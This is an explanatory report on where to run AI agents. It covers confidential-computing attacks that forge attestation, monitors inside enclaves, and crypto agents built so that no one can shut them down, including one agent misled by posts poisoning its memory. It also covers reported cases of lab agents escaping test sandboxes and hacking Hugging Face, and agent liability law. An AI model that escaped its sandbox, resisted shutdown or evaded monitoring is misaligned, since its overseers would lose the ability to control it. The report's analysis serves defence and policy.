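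Private Inference is one half of a package called Private Intelligence. The other half is zero data retention with Private Safety Processing, the misuse detector from the 2026 dispute over retention. The detector has to run where the text is readable, and OpenAI's August preview didn't name any hardware for it. OpenAI has since published a white paper on the detector, which Miller links to. A prospective customer should read it to find out whether the detector runs in an attested machine, who can check the attestation, and whether the published measurement matches code that an outsider has reviewed.

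### Physical attacks on the memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked against DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, from researchers at Purdue University, Georgia Tech and the company Synkhronix, worked against DDR5, which the newest servers use.

| Attack | Memory | Access needed | What the attacker gains |
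|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Physical access to install an interposer | An attestation key from Intel's older SGX technology |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Physical access to install an interposer | The ability to redirect or replay protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system's kernel | Keys from Intel and AMD confidential virtual machines, including some attestation keys |

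TEE.fail works because the Intel and AMD chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled text. An attacker who records the traffic while the processor is using a secret key can spot repeated values and deduce the key from them. The equipment costs about $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a setup. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes.

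The most damaging result was the theft of attestation keys. An attacker can use a stolen attestation key to sign a false report, whereas a stolen data key exposes the data on one machine. The law firm's program would find a genuine manufacturer's signature, the right random number and the right measurement, and would send the contract to an unprotected machine. The researchers obtained some of these keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status", according to their statement quoted in The Hacker News (2025).

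The attack also affects Nvidia's GPUs, although the interposer doesn't touch them. Nvidia's attestation relies on the confidential virtual machine to link the GPU's evidence to the right session. By forging that virtual machine's report, the researchers passed Nvidia's attestation while running an AI workload outside any TEE, as SecurityWeek also describes.

Intel and AMD both published advisories, but neither plans a fix, according to SC Media. The manufacturers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks like these. AMD excludes some attacks on memory, and Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

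This limit is reasonable if the customer mainly fears hackers, or employees of a model company that rents its servers, since they can't normally open the machine. It is much harder to defend if the customer fears the company that owns the data centre. That company has physical access and already controls the kernel, which are the two things the TEE.fail attack requires. *TEE.fail* points out that modern TEEs are supposed to protect data even from attackers with extensive control of the host.

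If customers accept a valid report from any chip, an attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use the key to impersonate a protected machine, even if the real data centre is well guarded. Customers can make this harder by accepting reports only from chips on a list of those the provider is known to own, but the provider then has to keep that list accurate.

Some attacks need no physical access. *CacheWarp* defeated part of AMD's protection through software in 2023, and in February 2025 Google found a flaw that let malicious processor microcode load, according to Unmitigated Risk. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, so a client should reject old firmware. The November 2026 breaches at NEAR AI and Phala required neither physical attacks nor attacks like these. On that evidence, a deployer should probably worry about faulty software and disabled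 protection before interposers, unless it has a specific reason to distrust the data centre.

### Monitoring text that no employee can read

A monitor inside a TEE can check conversations without exposing them to staff. Meta's Private Processing includes one called the Output Guard, a model that checks whether summaries of WhatsApp messages comply with Meta's standards. A monitor like this could also keep encrypted notes between sessions to detect misuse that builds up over several days, and send out only an alert.

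Confidential computing could also help detect attackers who spread their work across several companies' accounts. If one attacker used keys stolen from four companies, a detector inside a TEE could combine all four records without showing any company's text to the others or to the provider. The companies would have to agree to this in advance and trust the attested software to release only an alert.

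The privacy that makes confidential computing attractive also complicates the work that follows an alert, including the appeals, incidents and software updates that Tetali lists as challenges.

An appeal is hard to judge because the provider can read only what the customer chooses to share, and a dishonest customer could substitute a harmless conversation for the flagged one. The monitor could include a fingerprint of the flagged text in its alert, so that the provider could check that the customer had shared the right conversation. The provider still couldn't check that the customer had shared the related conversations needed to understand it.

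During an incident, engineers can't open a shell on the protected machine, because an attacker or a curious employee could use the same access. Phala's bypass mode shows how dangerous such an exception can be. Investigators instead depend on any logs outside the TEE and on what the software's designers chose to record before they knew what would go wrong.

Updating the monitor is difficult because any fix changes its measurement. An app with a built-in list of accepted values, like the one from jer and extro, will reject the new monitor until the user installs a new release of the app. If an attacker has found a way past the old monitor, the provider must either keep running it or cut off users who haven't updated. Clients could instead accept any version the provider has signed. This allows quick fixes, but the provider could also sign a version that copies every prompt.

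Providers can reduce this risk with a public log of every version, which prevents them from secretly giving one customer special software. But someone has to read each new version, and a harmful one may run for a while before anyone notices. Miller describes public logs as evidence of what ran on a given day, so they help more with auditing than with prevention.

Publishing the monitor's rules can also make it less effective, because attackers can practise against them. If the rules are secret, outsiders can tell whether the monitor has changed but not what it looks for. A provider might begin by flagging weapons development and later add political speech, and outsiders would know only that something had changed. An independent auditor could inspect the rules in confidence and publish the fingerprint of the approved version, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

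Any route for text to reach human reviewers needs the same scrutiny. In an earlier account of its privacy plans, OpenAI said automated systems might refer cases of serious misuse, such as threats to life, to a small team of reviewers. Its August 2026 preview for business customers largely rules out such referrals. An attested machine could count how often it releases text and publish a signed total, which would at least reveal a sudden increase.

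### Agents designed to keep everyone out

The same protection can prevent an agent's developer from controlling it. Some cryptocurrency developers want this, so they build "self-sovereign" agents, which keep the keys to their own digital wallets inside a TEE. Investors may trust such an agent more because no person can take its money and disappear.

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed eight people with experience of deploying these agents, including developers, founders and an academic, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also analysed eight recordings from a 2025 summit on agents and the Ethereum blockchain. The sample is small, and it probably favours people who like the idea, because the researchers found interviewees by emailing known developers and through referrals. The study is more useful for learning how such agents work than for estimating how many people can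 control them.

One developer described an agent that ran entirely inside a TEE and managed its own email and Twitter accounts, which the developer couldn't access. But the developer's company also offered a key management system to govern updates and execution. Depending on the setup, one keyholder, several keyholders together or a vote by a blockchain organisation could control the agent. The agent's independence therefore depended on who held those powers as well as on the TEE.

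The interviews suggest several other ways to intervene:

- The agent's designers can build in a stop. In an experiment called Spore.fun, the server stops running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks.
- Outside companies can cut off its data or its access to a model. One interviewee expected most current agents to collapse if this happened.
- People can approve or veto risky actions, as another interviewee proposed, if the agent's software requires their approval.

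The Spore.fun mechanism isn't much of a safety measure, because it responds to a token's price and not to what the agent does. A harmful agent with enthusiastic investors would keep running. Cutting off access to a model is more useful, but an agent that runs an open-weight model inside the TEE doesn't depend on an outside model company.

A machine's owner can switch it off even when a TEE prevents them from reading or altering the agent running on it. But the agent may have a copy elsewhere. Some agents rent computing power from a network of independent hosts and can continue as long as they can pay. The interviewee who proposed vetoes said it was technically very difficult to prove that an agent had shut down permanently.

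Hu and colleagues write that developers can't shut down these agents once deployed on such infrastructure, but their interviews support a narrower conclusion. Most of the agents their interviewees described still depended on someone, though an agent with no built-in stop, no keyholder, its own model and hosts in many places might be close to unstoppable.

Confidential computing doesn't stop an agent from taking in false information. In the Spore.fun experiment, opponents repeatedly posted about "Betty's token" in an agent's Twitter feed until the agent treated the token as its own. The TEE protected the agent's memory from the host, but the agent had stored the false information itself. If nobody has permission to correct that memory, the agent may keep acting on it.

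TEE.fail also weakens the promise to investors. On a network of independent hosts, the person with physical access to the machine may be a stranger, who could try to extract the wallet's key with about $1,000 of equipment. Meanwhile, a regulator or the agent's own developer, without access to that machine, might be unable to inspect the agent. The interviewee who described how hard it is to prove a shutdown also warned that it is very difficult to have a kill switch inside a TEE unless someone deliberately builds one in.

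## Who answers for harm an agent does

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, the US appeals judge Milan Smith (2026) found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. Claims over losses that agents cause therefore rest mostly on older law. Contract law enforces what the parties agreed, negligence law makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause, and product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. Regulators can also fine a company, but the victim doesn't receive the money.

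### One deletion in three arrangements

Suppose an accounting firm asks an agent to remove duplicate files from a client's folder. The agent mistakes six years of invoices for duplicates and deletes them. The firm has no backup, and the client, a small company, spends $200,000 rebuilding its records.

| | Provider-hosted | Client-side | Third-party sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had control? | The developer ran the loop and the command; the firm chose the permissions | The firm ran the loop and the command, and chose the permissions | The developer ran the loop, the sandbox company ran the command, and the firm chose the permissions |
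| Who could foresee the harm? | Developer in general, firm in particular | Developer in general, firm in particular | Developer in general, firm in particular |
| Who holds the evidence? | The developer, though the firm can fetch the session log | The firm; the developer may have the conversation | The developer has the session log, and the sandbox company has the system events |
| Which contracts apply? | Client and firm; firm and developer | Client and firm; firm and developer | The same two, plus one with the sandbox company |

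In all three cases, the client will probably claim against the accounting firm first. The client gave the firm its records and may not know which AI company the firm uses. The firm also made the decisions that led most directly to the loss, which were to let the agent delete files and to keep no backup. Hosting matters more when the firm tries to recover the money from someone else.

With provider-hosted execution, the firm can argue that the developer's program relayed the delete command and could have asked for confirmation first. With client-side execution, the command ran on the firm's machine under the firm's rules. The firm can still blame the model's output or the design of the loop, since the developer usually wrote the loop even though the firm ran it. But the main evidence is a log the firm could have edited, so the developer may dispute it.

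A third-party sandbox adds another possible cause. The agent may have deleted only real duplicates, and the sandbox company may then have restored an old copy of the folder over the new one. The restoration wouldn't appear in the developer's log, so the firm might need records from both companies to know which one to blame.

The developer and the firm each know part of what makes the harm foreseeable. The developer knows how often its agents exceed their instructions, and the firm knows that the folder holds the only copy. Developers can share their part by publishing test results. Anthropic, for example, has published how often its automatic reviewer misses overeager actions, so neither Anthropic nor a customer can easily claim to be surprised by such an action.

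### What the contracts leave to the deployer

The standard business terms of the large AI companies leave most of this loss with the customer. In their 2025 terms, Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied their services "as is", excluded indirect losses and capped most liability at the fees the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Anthropic also specifically excluded liability for lost data. AWS's customer agreement made customers responsible for backing up their own content.

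If the firm had paid the developer $12,000 in the past year, it could recover at most $12,000 of the $200,000, even if it proved the developer entirely at fault. The firm might recover nothing if a court treated the deleted invoices as lost data, which the terms exclude. A sandbox company that charged $1,500 a year under similar terms would add at most $1,500. The cap doesn't bind the client, who never agreed to it, so the firm could owe the full amount and recover less than a tenth of it.

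The same terms include an indemnity, a promise to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against the customer. The indemnities from Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with intellectual property, such as claims that the model's output copied someone's work. The generative AI indemnities from Microsoft, Google and AWS also centred on intellectual property. None of these indemnities covers a client whose invoices have disappeared. The customer also agreed to cover some claims against the developer, such as those over data the customer had supplied.

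Companies often revise these terms, and large customers can negotiate them. A deployer should look for the liability cap, the treatment of lost data and any indemnity for an agent's actions, as opposed to the text it writes. If the agent runs in a third-party sandbox, the deployer should also check that the contract requires the sandbox company to preserve its logs after an incident and hand them over.

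### Negligence and California's suit against OpenAI

To win a negligence claim in the United States, a claimant generally must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*, under which failing to take a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

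If the chance of a wrongful deletion is 1% a year, the expected annual loss from the missing invoices is 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000. A backup costing $500 a year would have been worth buying, so the firm was careless. The developer may have been careless too. If it has 10,000 similar customers, their expected losses come to $20 million a year. A $1 million confirmation step before large deletions would have been worth adding even if it prevented only a tenth of those losses, or $2 million a year. If both were careless, many US states would divide the loss between them according to fault.

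The client would face another obstacle in suing the developer directly, because US courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties with no contract. Courts differ on whether erased data count as damaged property. Product liability has a similar limit. Courts have also not settled whether a hosted AI service is a product at all, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot go ahead.

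California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The reported allegations follow the pattern of a negligence case, covering care, causation and foreseeability. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the claim that OpenAI knowingly tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports the state's view that the missing safeguards led to the attack. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

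California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are, a claim closer to consumer protection than to negligence. A traditional product liability claim would fit the break-in poorly, because the agents were taking an internal test and Hugging Face wasn't using a product that OpenAI had sold it. The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, according to the headline of the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

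No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI has published its own account of its agents breaking into Hugging Face, so the break-in is well established. California still has to prove that OpenAI broke a legal duty. OpenAI's timeline will probably help the state, because it shows that staff had seen warning signs in May and June and let the tests continue. OpenAI could argue that an agent leaving its sandbox doesn't make an attack on another company foreseeable.

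OpenAI has replied publicly that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). It also says every major AI lab faces the problem. In US negligence law, common practice in an industry is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. The argument could hurt OpenAI, because a problem that every lab has is easier to foresee. An AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) attributes to Bonta a count of "80 known incidents", which may be meant to support this point.

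The case is a poor guide to the accounting firm's dispute. OpenAI hosted every part of those agents and shared control with nobody, so a ruling against it would establish little about a developer whose customer runs the tools.

### Whose access it was in Amazon v. Perplexity

A different court case has already depended on where an agent runs. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and includes an agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's computer.

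Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents weren't welcome in the store. Comet didn't send the identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) also complained that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment methods but disclaimed responsibility for data security. Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge who had called the case close ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of the store while the suit continued.

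The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The appeal was decided on the word "accessed", and Smith reasoned as follows:

1. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system or part of one.
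2. The law punishes "whoever" does this, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one that accesses anything.
3. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The user entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help.
4. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could also have made ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime.

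Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith distinguished that case partly because the court had assumed access without discussing it, which is a fairly weak reason. A better one may be that the earlier opinion implied that Power itself had accessed Facebook's servers.

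*Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes this as a question no court had decided before. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, suggests that developers may gain some protection from CFAA claims. That protection probably depends on where the browser runs. If Perplexity ran it in its own data centre, its machines would contact Amazon directly and the third step would fail, so the legal result could differ even if the same model bought the same item for the same user.

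The ruling concerned a temporary order, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other law, including negligence, and whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself count as gaining entry. Amazon can still regulate its store through the terms its customers accept.

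Amazon again asked the Ninth Circuit to intervene and lost on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that accusation, it may have the different facts that Smith left room for.

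In the same week, Amazon blocked another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, and showed users a notice that an unauthorised agent had broken terms the users had agreed to. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords and uses them from secure storage. Constantin doesn't report a response from Meta to the block itself.

The Perplexity ruling creates a risk for users and deployers, because if the user is the one who accesses the site, the user is also most likely to have broken its terms. The accounting firm should therefore check the terms of any outside service where its agent logs in with a staff member's account, even if the agent's developer has no legal trouble.

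### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties that apply before any loss occurs. It defines a provider as a person or organization that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. A company that builds its own agent around a purchased model can be both, even if only its staff use the agent.

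The duties on logs and human oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help run critical infrastructure. An agent that only tidies an accountant's folders isn't high-risk. But a company can make an ordinary office agent high-risk by using it to reject job applicants, for example. Under Article 25, the company then takes on the provider's duties as well.

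Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep those logs for at least six months, each "to the extent such logs are under their control". Where the agent runs therefore largely determines who has to keep its records. The duty falls mainly on the provider if it hosts all of the execution, and mainly on the deployer if the deployer runs the loop and stores the log.

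The division between provider and deployer fits logs at a sandbox company less well, because that company may be neither. Whether its customer controls the logs probably depends on the contract. It is similarly unclear whether a deployer controls logs that it can download, so one that relies on OpenAI's 30-day compliance export should keep its own copies for the full six months rather than count on arguing that it never controlled the originals.

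Human oversight also requires work from both the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can supervise it, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The law therefore requires both a way to stop the system and a trained person at the deployer who is allowed to use it. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents.

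None of these high-risk duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start in August, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as machinery. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

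The AI Act also doesn't give victims a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to claim that someone was at fault for harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. National law still applies, and a claimant may be able to use a breach of the Act as evidence of carelessness. If the deleted records contained information about people, EU data protection law applies too. It treats accidental destruction as a data breach, and the people affected can claim compensation from the firm or, in narrower circumstances, from a company that processed the data for it.

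### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must have it in national law by that date. The 1985 directive still governs older products, but a substantial modification after that date, including one made through a software update, can bring them under the new rules.

The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats an AI system's developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its supplier isn't acting commercially. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

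The directive also extends responsibility beyond the day of sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Control includes being able to supply updates. A developer that serves a model from its own data centre clearly has that ability, and so does one that updates an agent program on a customer's laptop. It's less clear whether the developer of an open-weight model has control, because it can publish a better version but can't install it on anyone's machine.

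People harmed by software often struggle to get the evidence they need, and the directive addresses this. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

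These rules work best when the manufacturer hosts the log. A developer with a zero data retention agreement may have no record of the conversation, so a court can hardly order it to produce one. The claimant would then have to rely on the presumption for difficult cases, or on records from the deployer.

The accounting client would still lose under this directive, which covers only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the data is also used privately. If an agent instead deletes family photographs from a private person's computer, that person can claim the cost of recovering them. If a free backup restores everything, there may be no loss to claim.

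The family would also avoid two of the accounting firm's difficulties. If a defective model and a defective sandbox both contributed, the family could recover the whole sum from either manufacturer and leave the manufacturers to divide the cost. Neither manufacturer could use its contract terms to limit what it owes the family. The strongest European rules on compensation therefore protect private users, while a business must rely mainly on its contracts and national law.

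### The planned European investigations

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and these already apply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing a 4 December Bloomberg report, wrote that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

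The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models. It also described a dispute over whether the law covers such tests. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market.

The wording gives the companies a credible argument that they are exempt. The exemption clearly covers internal tests of unreleased models. It doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as deliberate testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. An agent that escapes from a sandbox reaches the real world without anyone intending to test it there.

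The Commission can reply with Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk, to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the exemption covered everything before release. The exemption also can't cover tests of a model that is already on the market. Whether it applies may therefore depend on which model was running in each incident and whether that model counts as a version of a released one.

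Even if the exemption applies, Article 2 requires the research to comply with other EU law, and a company whose servers an agent damages can still sue under national law. An investigation could change how OpenAI and Anthropic test their agents, but any fine would go to the public budget, not to the damaged company.

### Whether liability should follow control

There is a strong economic case for making whoever controls an agent pay for the harm it does. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. A developer that runs the agent's loop can add a confirmation step for every customer at once. A deployer that runs the tools can keep backups and deny the agent permission to delete. Making each party pay for the failures it could have prevented gives it a reason to prevent them.

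If courts treat monitoring as evidence of control, a developer can reduce its liability by not monitoring. Suppose that agents cause $1 million of harm a year to a developer's customers, and that courts hold a developer that doesn't monitor liable for 10% of it, or $100,000. If the developer starts monitoring, it prevents 40% of the harm, but courts now hold it liable for half of the remaining $600,000, or $300,000, because it could see what was happening. Monitoring reduces the total harm by $400,000 but leaves the developer paying $200,000 more, plus the cost of the monitor.

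Let *H* be the yearly harm an agent does without monitoring, *r* the share of that harm that monitoring prevents and *c* the cost of monitoring. Let *s*₀ be the developer's share of liability if it doesn't monitor and *s*₁ its share if it does. The developer saves money by monitoring only if *s*₀*H* − *s*₁(1 − *r*)*H* > *c*. Courts can correct the incentive by asking what the developer could reasonably have monitored instead of what it did monitor, so that its share is the same either way. If that share is 50%, *H* is $1 million and *r* is 40%, monitoring cuts the developer's bill from $500,000 to $300,000 and is worthwhile at any cost below $200,000.

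These numbers are invented, and it is hard to tell how strongly the incentive affects real companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have designed systems that leave conversations with the customer, but regulated customers had asked for this, so liability may not be the reason. The incentive in the Perplexity case is slightly different. Perplexity wasn't the one accessing Amazon, even though it received screenshots of what its users were doing. The ruling gives developers a reason to run the browser on the user's machine, but no reason to stop monitoring what happens there.

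If developers might have to pay for any harm they could have caught by monitoring, they would be reluctant to offer zero data retention or to let hospitals and law firms keep their own records. Courts could reduce this reluctance by focusing on precautions that don't require reading anyone's text. For example, a developer can make its agent ask before deleting many files, ship it with narrow permissions, and give the customer a complete log.

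The Product Liability Directive comes close to this approach. The test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, so a developer can't strengthen its defence by not looking for problems. The directive's disclosure rules are weaker because they cover only the evidence a company has. The AI Act's rule on logs has the same limit for each company, but every high-risk system must be able to produce a log, which makes it less likely that nobody involved has a record.

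## Choosing an arrangement for a given job

A company deciding where to run an agent should first rule out the arrangements that fail its essential requirements, then compare prices only among the rest. The table lists five questions in the order to ask them.

| Question | Answers that rule an arrangement out | Answers that only add cost |
|---|---|---|
| What must the agent reach? | Work that continues while laptops are closed rules out laptops | Private systems call for a tunnel or a sandbox inside the company's network |
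| What data may leave? | "None" leaves only a fully local agent; "none that the provider keeps" rules out most hosted services | Processing only in the US raises Anthropic's token prices by 10% |
| Who must be able to stop it? | A deployer that must be able to kill any process itself can't use provider-hosted execution | Stopping agents on laptops takes remote-management software |
| Who will staff the monitoring? | "Nobody" rules out anything the company would have to run itself | Cover at night and on weekends |
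| Which model does the work need? | The strongest closed models rule out a fully local agent | A larger model costs more per token |

The choice of model comes last because it changes fastest. A better model may appear within months, while a company's rules about data may stay the same for years.

Companies often answer the data question too strictly. Taken literally, "Our code must not leave" permits only a fully local agent, because any file the agent reads goes to whoever runs the model. Most companies probably mean that nobody may copy the whole repository, or that the provider may not keep what it receives, and either rule leaves more options.

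The question about stopping also covers who could stop the agent against the company's wishes. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 disappeared from Amazon Bedrock after three days. A company that couldn't tolerate such an interruption needs a loop that can switch providers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Private Beta for Company-Run Claude Agent Infrastructure* (2026) notes that self-hosted Managed Agents can do this.

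Sometimes no arrangement is acceptable on all five questions, for example when the data can't leave the company but the work needs the strongest closed model. The company then has to divide the job or have people do the sensitive part.

### Feature limits

Some limits are easy to miss until late in a purchase. The table combines several of Anthropic's documentation pages from late 2026.

| Arrangement | Zero data retention | US health data | Other limits |
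|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Managed Agents | No | No | No discount for batch processing |
| Managed Agents with a self-hosted sandbox | No | No | No files or repositories attached to a session |
| Self-hosted Managed Agents | Yes, under "Legacy ZDR" | No | Private beta, price on request |
| Claude Code on self-hosted runners | No | No | Team and Enterprise plans only; no Code Review or Claude Security sessions |
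| Claude Code on laptops | Yes, for eligible business accounts | No | Personal accounts fall outside the agreement |

Runners also work better for companies that keep their code on GitHub. According to Anthropic, developers have to use a special command to start a session on code stored elsewhere, so they can't start it from a browser or phone.

Zero data retention doesn't cover every feature of Anthropic's service, and customers may not be warned when they use a feature that isn't covered. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that requests from a customer set up for health data fail if they use an ineligible feature, but that customers with zero retention shouldn't rely on such a block. Newer versions of the web search tool, for example, are ineligible on their default settings because they run code to filter results. A bank could therefore sign a zero data retention agreement and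 still have Anthropic store some of its text.

Zero retention can also remove a record the company wanted. Without it, when Claude Code runs on a user's machine, Anthropic keeps the session transcript for six years by default, and the company can retrieve it through the Compliance API. Under zero retention, the API doesn't capture these sessions, so the company has to collect its own logs.

A company can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace to use Anthropic's newest models there, and keep zero retention everywhere else.

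### A bank with 50 developers

Suppose a bank has 50 developers, each using four agent hours a day for 20 days a month, or 4,000 agent hours a month in total. The bank allows its code to go to a model company, but not its customers' records. The agents need access to internal build servers, and the security team wants to be able to shut down the agents' tools itself.

Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Managed Agents at $0.08 per session-hour in November 2026, so 4,000 hours cost $320. Anthropic charges only while a session is running, not while it waits for a developer's reply.

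Tokens cost far more than the session fee. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 uses $0.50 of tokens, so 4,000 hours would cost $2,000. Real use is probably much heavier. In August 2026, Anthropic put the average cost of Claude Code in large companies at about $13 per developer per active day, with 90% of users below $30. At that average, the bank would pay $13,000 a month, about 40 times the session fee. Anthropic's monthly average of $150 to $250 per developer gives a lower total, $7,500 to $12,500, presumably because many developers don't use Claude Code every working day. These averages don't show how many hours the agents ran, so the bank should measure its own use in a pilot.

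Smaller charges can also exceed the session fee. Web searches cost $10 per 1,000, so ten searches per agent hour would add $400. Keeping all processing in the US would add $1,300 to a $13,000 token bill.

Slow approvals cost money. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests in an hour, each adding 1,000 tokens to the history it resends. It sends 1.275 million tokens in total, which would cost $5.10 at the normal price for Opus 5.5. With prompt caching, which lets the provider reuse text it has already processed, the cost falls to about $0.50. But the cache normally expires after five minutes. If the agent waits longer than that for an approval near the end of the run, processing the history again costs about $0.25. One such wait per agent hour would add about $1,000 a month. This is a reason to ask for fewer approvals and answer them quickly, but not a good reason to drop them.

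The next table adds staff costs, assuming a full-time engineer costs $16,000 a month. The staffing levels are guesses that the bank should replace with its own. The split arrangement here is Managed Agents with a self-hosted sandbox. Anthropic's price list shows no discount for customers who supply the sandbox, so the session fee stays the same. The $200 for machines is based on the $0.05 an hour that Anthropic charges for containers in a separate product.

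| Monthly cost | Hosted | Laptops | Split | Fully local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session fee | $320 | None | $320 | None |
| Tokens | $13,000 | $13,000 | $13,000 | None |
| Extra machines | None | None | $200 | Servers for the model |
| Staff | $4,000 (a quarter of an engineer) | $8,000 (half) | $12,000 (three quarters) | $32,000 (two) |
| Total | $17,320 | $21,000 | $25,520 | $32,000 plus servers |

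The hosted agent is cheapest, but it fails the bank's own requirement because the security team couldn't kill its processes directly. The fully local agent meets every requirement on data and control, but two engineers would cost more than the whole token bill, even before the cost of chips.

Of the other two, the split arrangement is probably better for this bank if it can accept Anthropic storing the transcripts. It costs about $90 more per developer each month than laptops, which is less than an hour of an engineer's pay. In return, the bank can enforce its network rules in one place instead of on 50 laptops. If the bank insists on zero retention, it can't use the split arrangement, and laptops are the best choice, at least until it can get access to self-hosted Managed Agents and find out the price.

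Neither choice protects customer records if the agents can query them, so the bank should give the agents invented test data instead.

### Staffing

When Anthropic made self-hosted runners available for Claude Code, it strongly recommended its hosted version for most enterprises and told the rest to assign engineers to setup and maintenance. Anthropic has an interest in recommending a service it sells, but it doesn't obviously earn more from the hosted version, because Claude Code sessions draw on a customer's usage in the same way wherever they run.

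The customer takes on considerable work, including building and updating the software image, running the machines and controlling their network. Each runner serves one person at a time, so the bank would need 50 runners if all 50 of its developers were active at once. An optional program can start runners as sessions arrive, but the bank has to operate that too.

The media company Every stopped running its own agents for this reason and moved to Managed Agents, according to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026). Its small team had been spending much of its time repairing crashes and renewing expired logins for dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented virtual machines. One small company's experience is weak evidence about a bank with its own operations department, but the bank would have similar chores.

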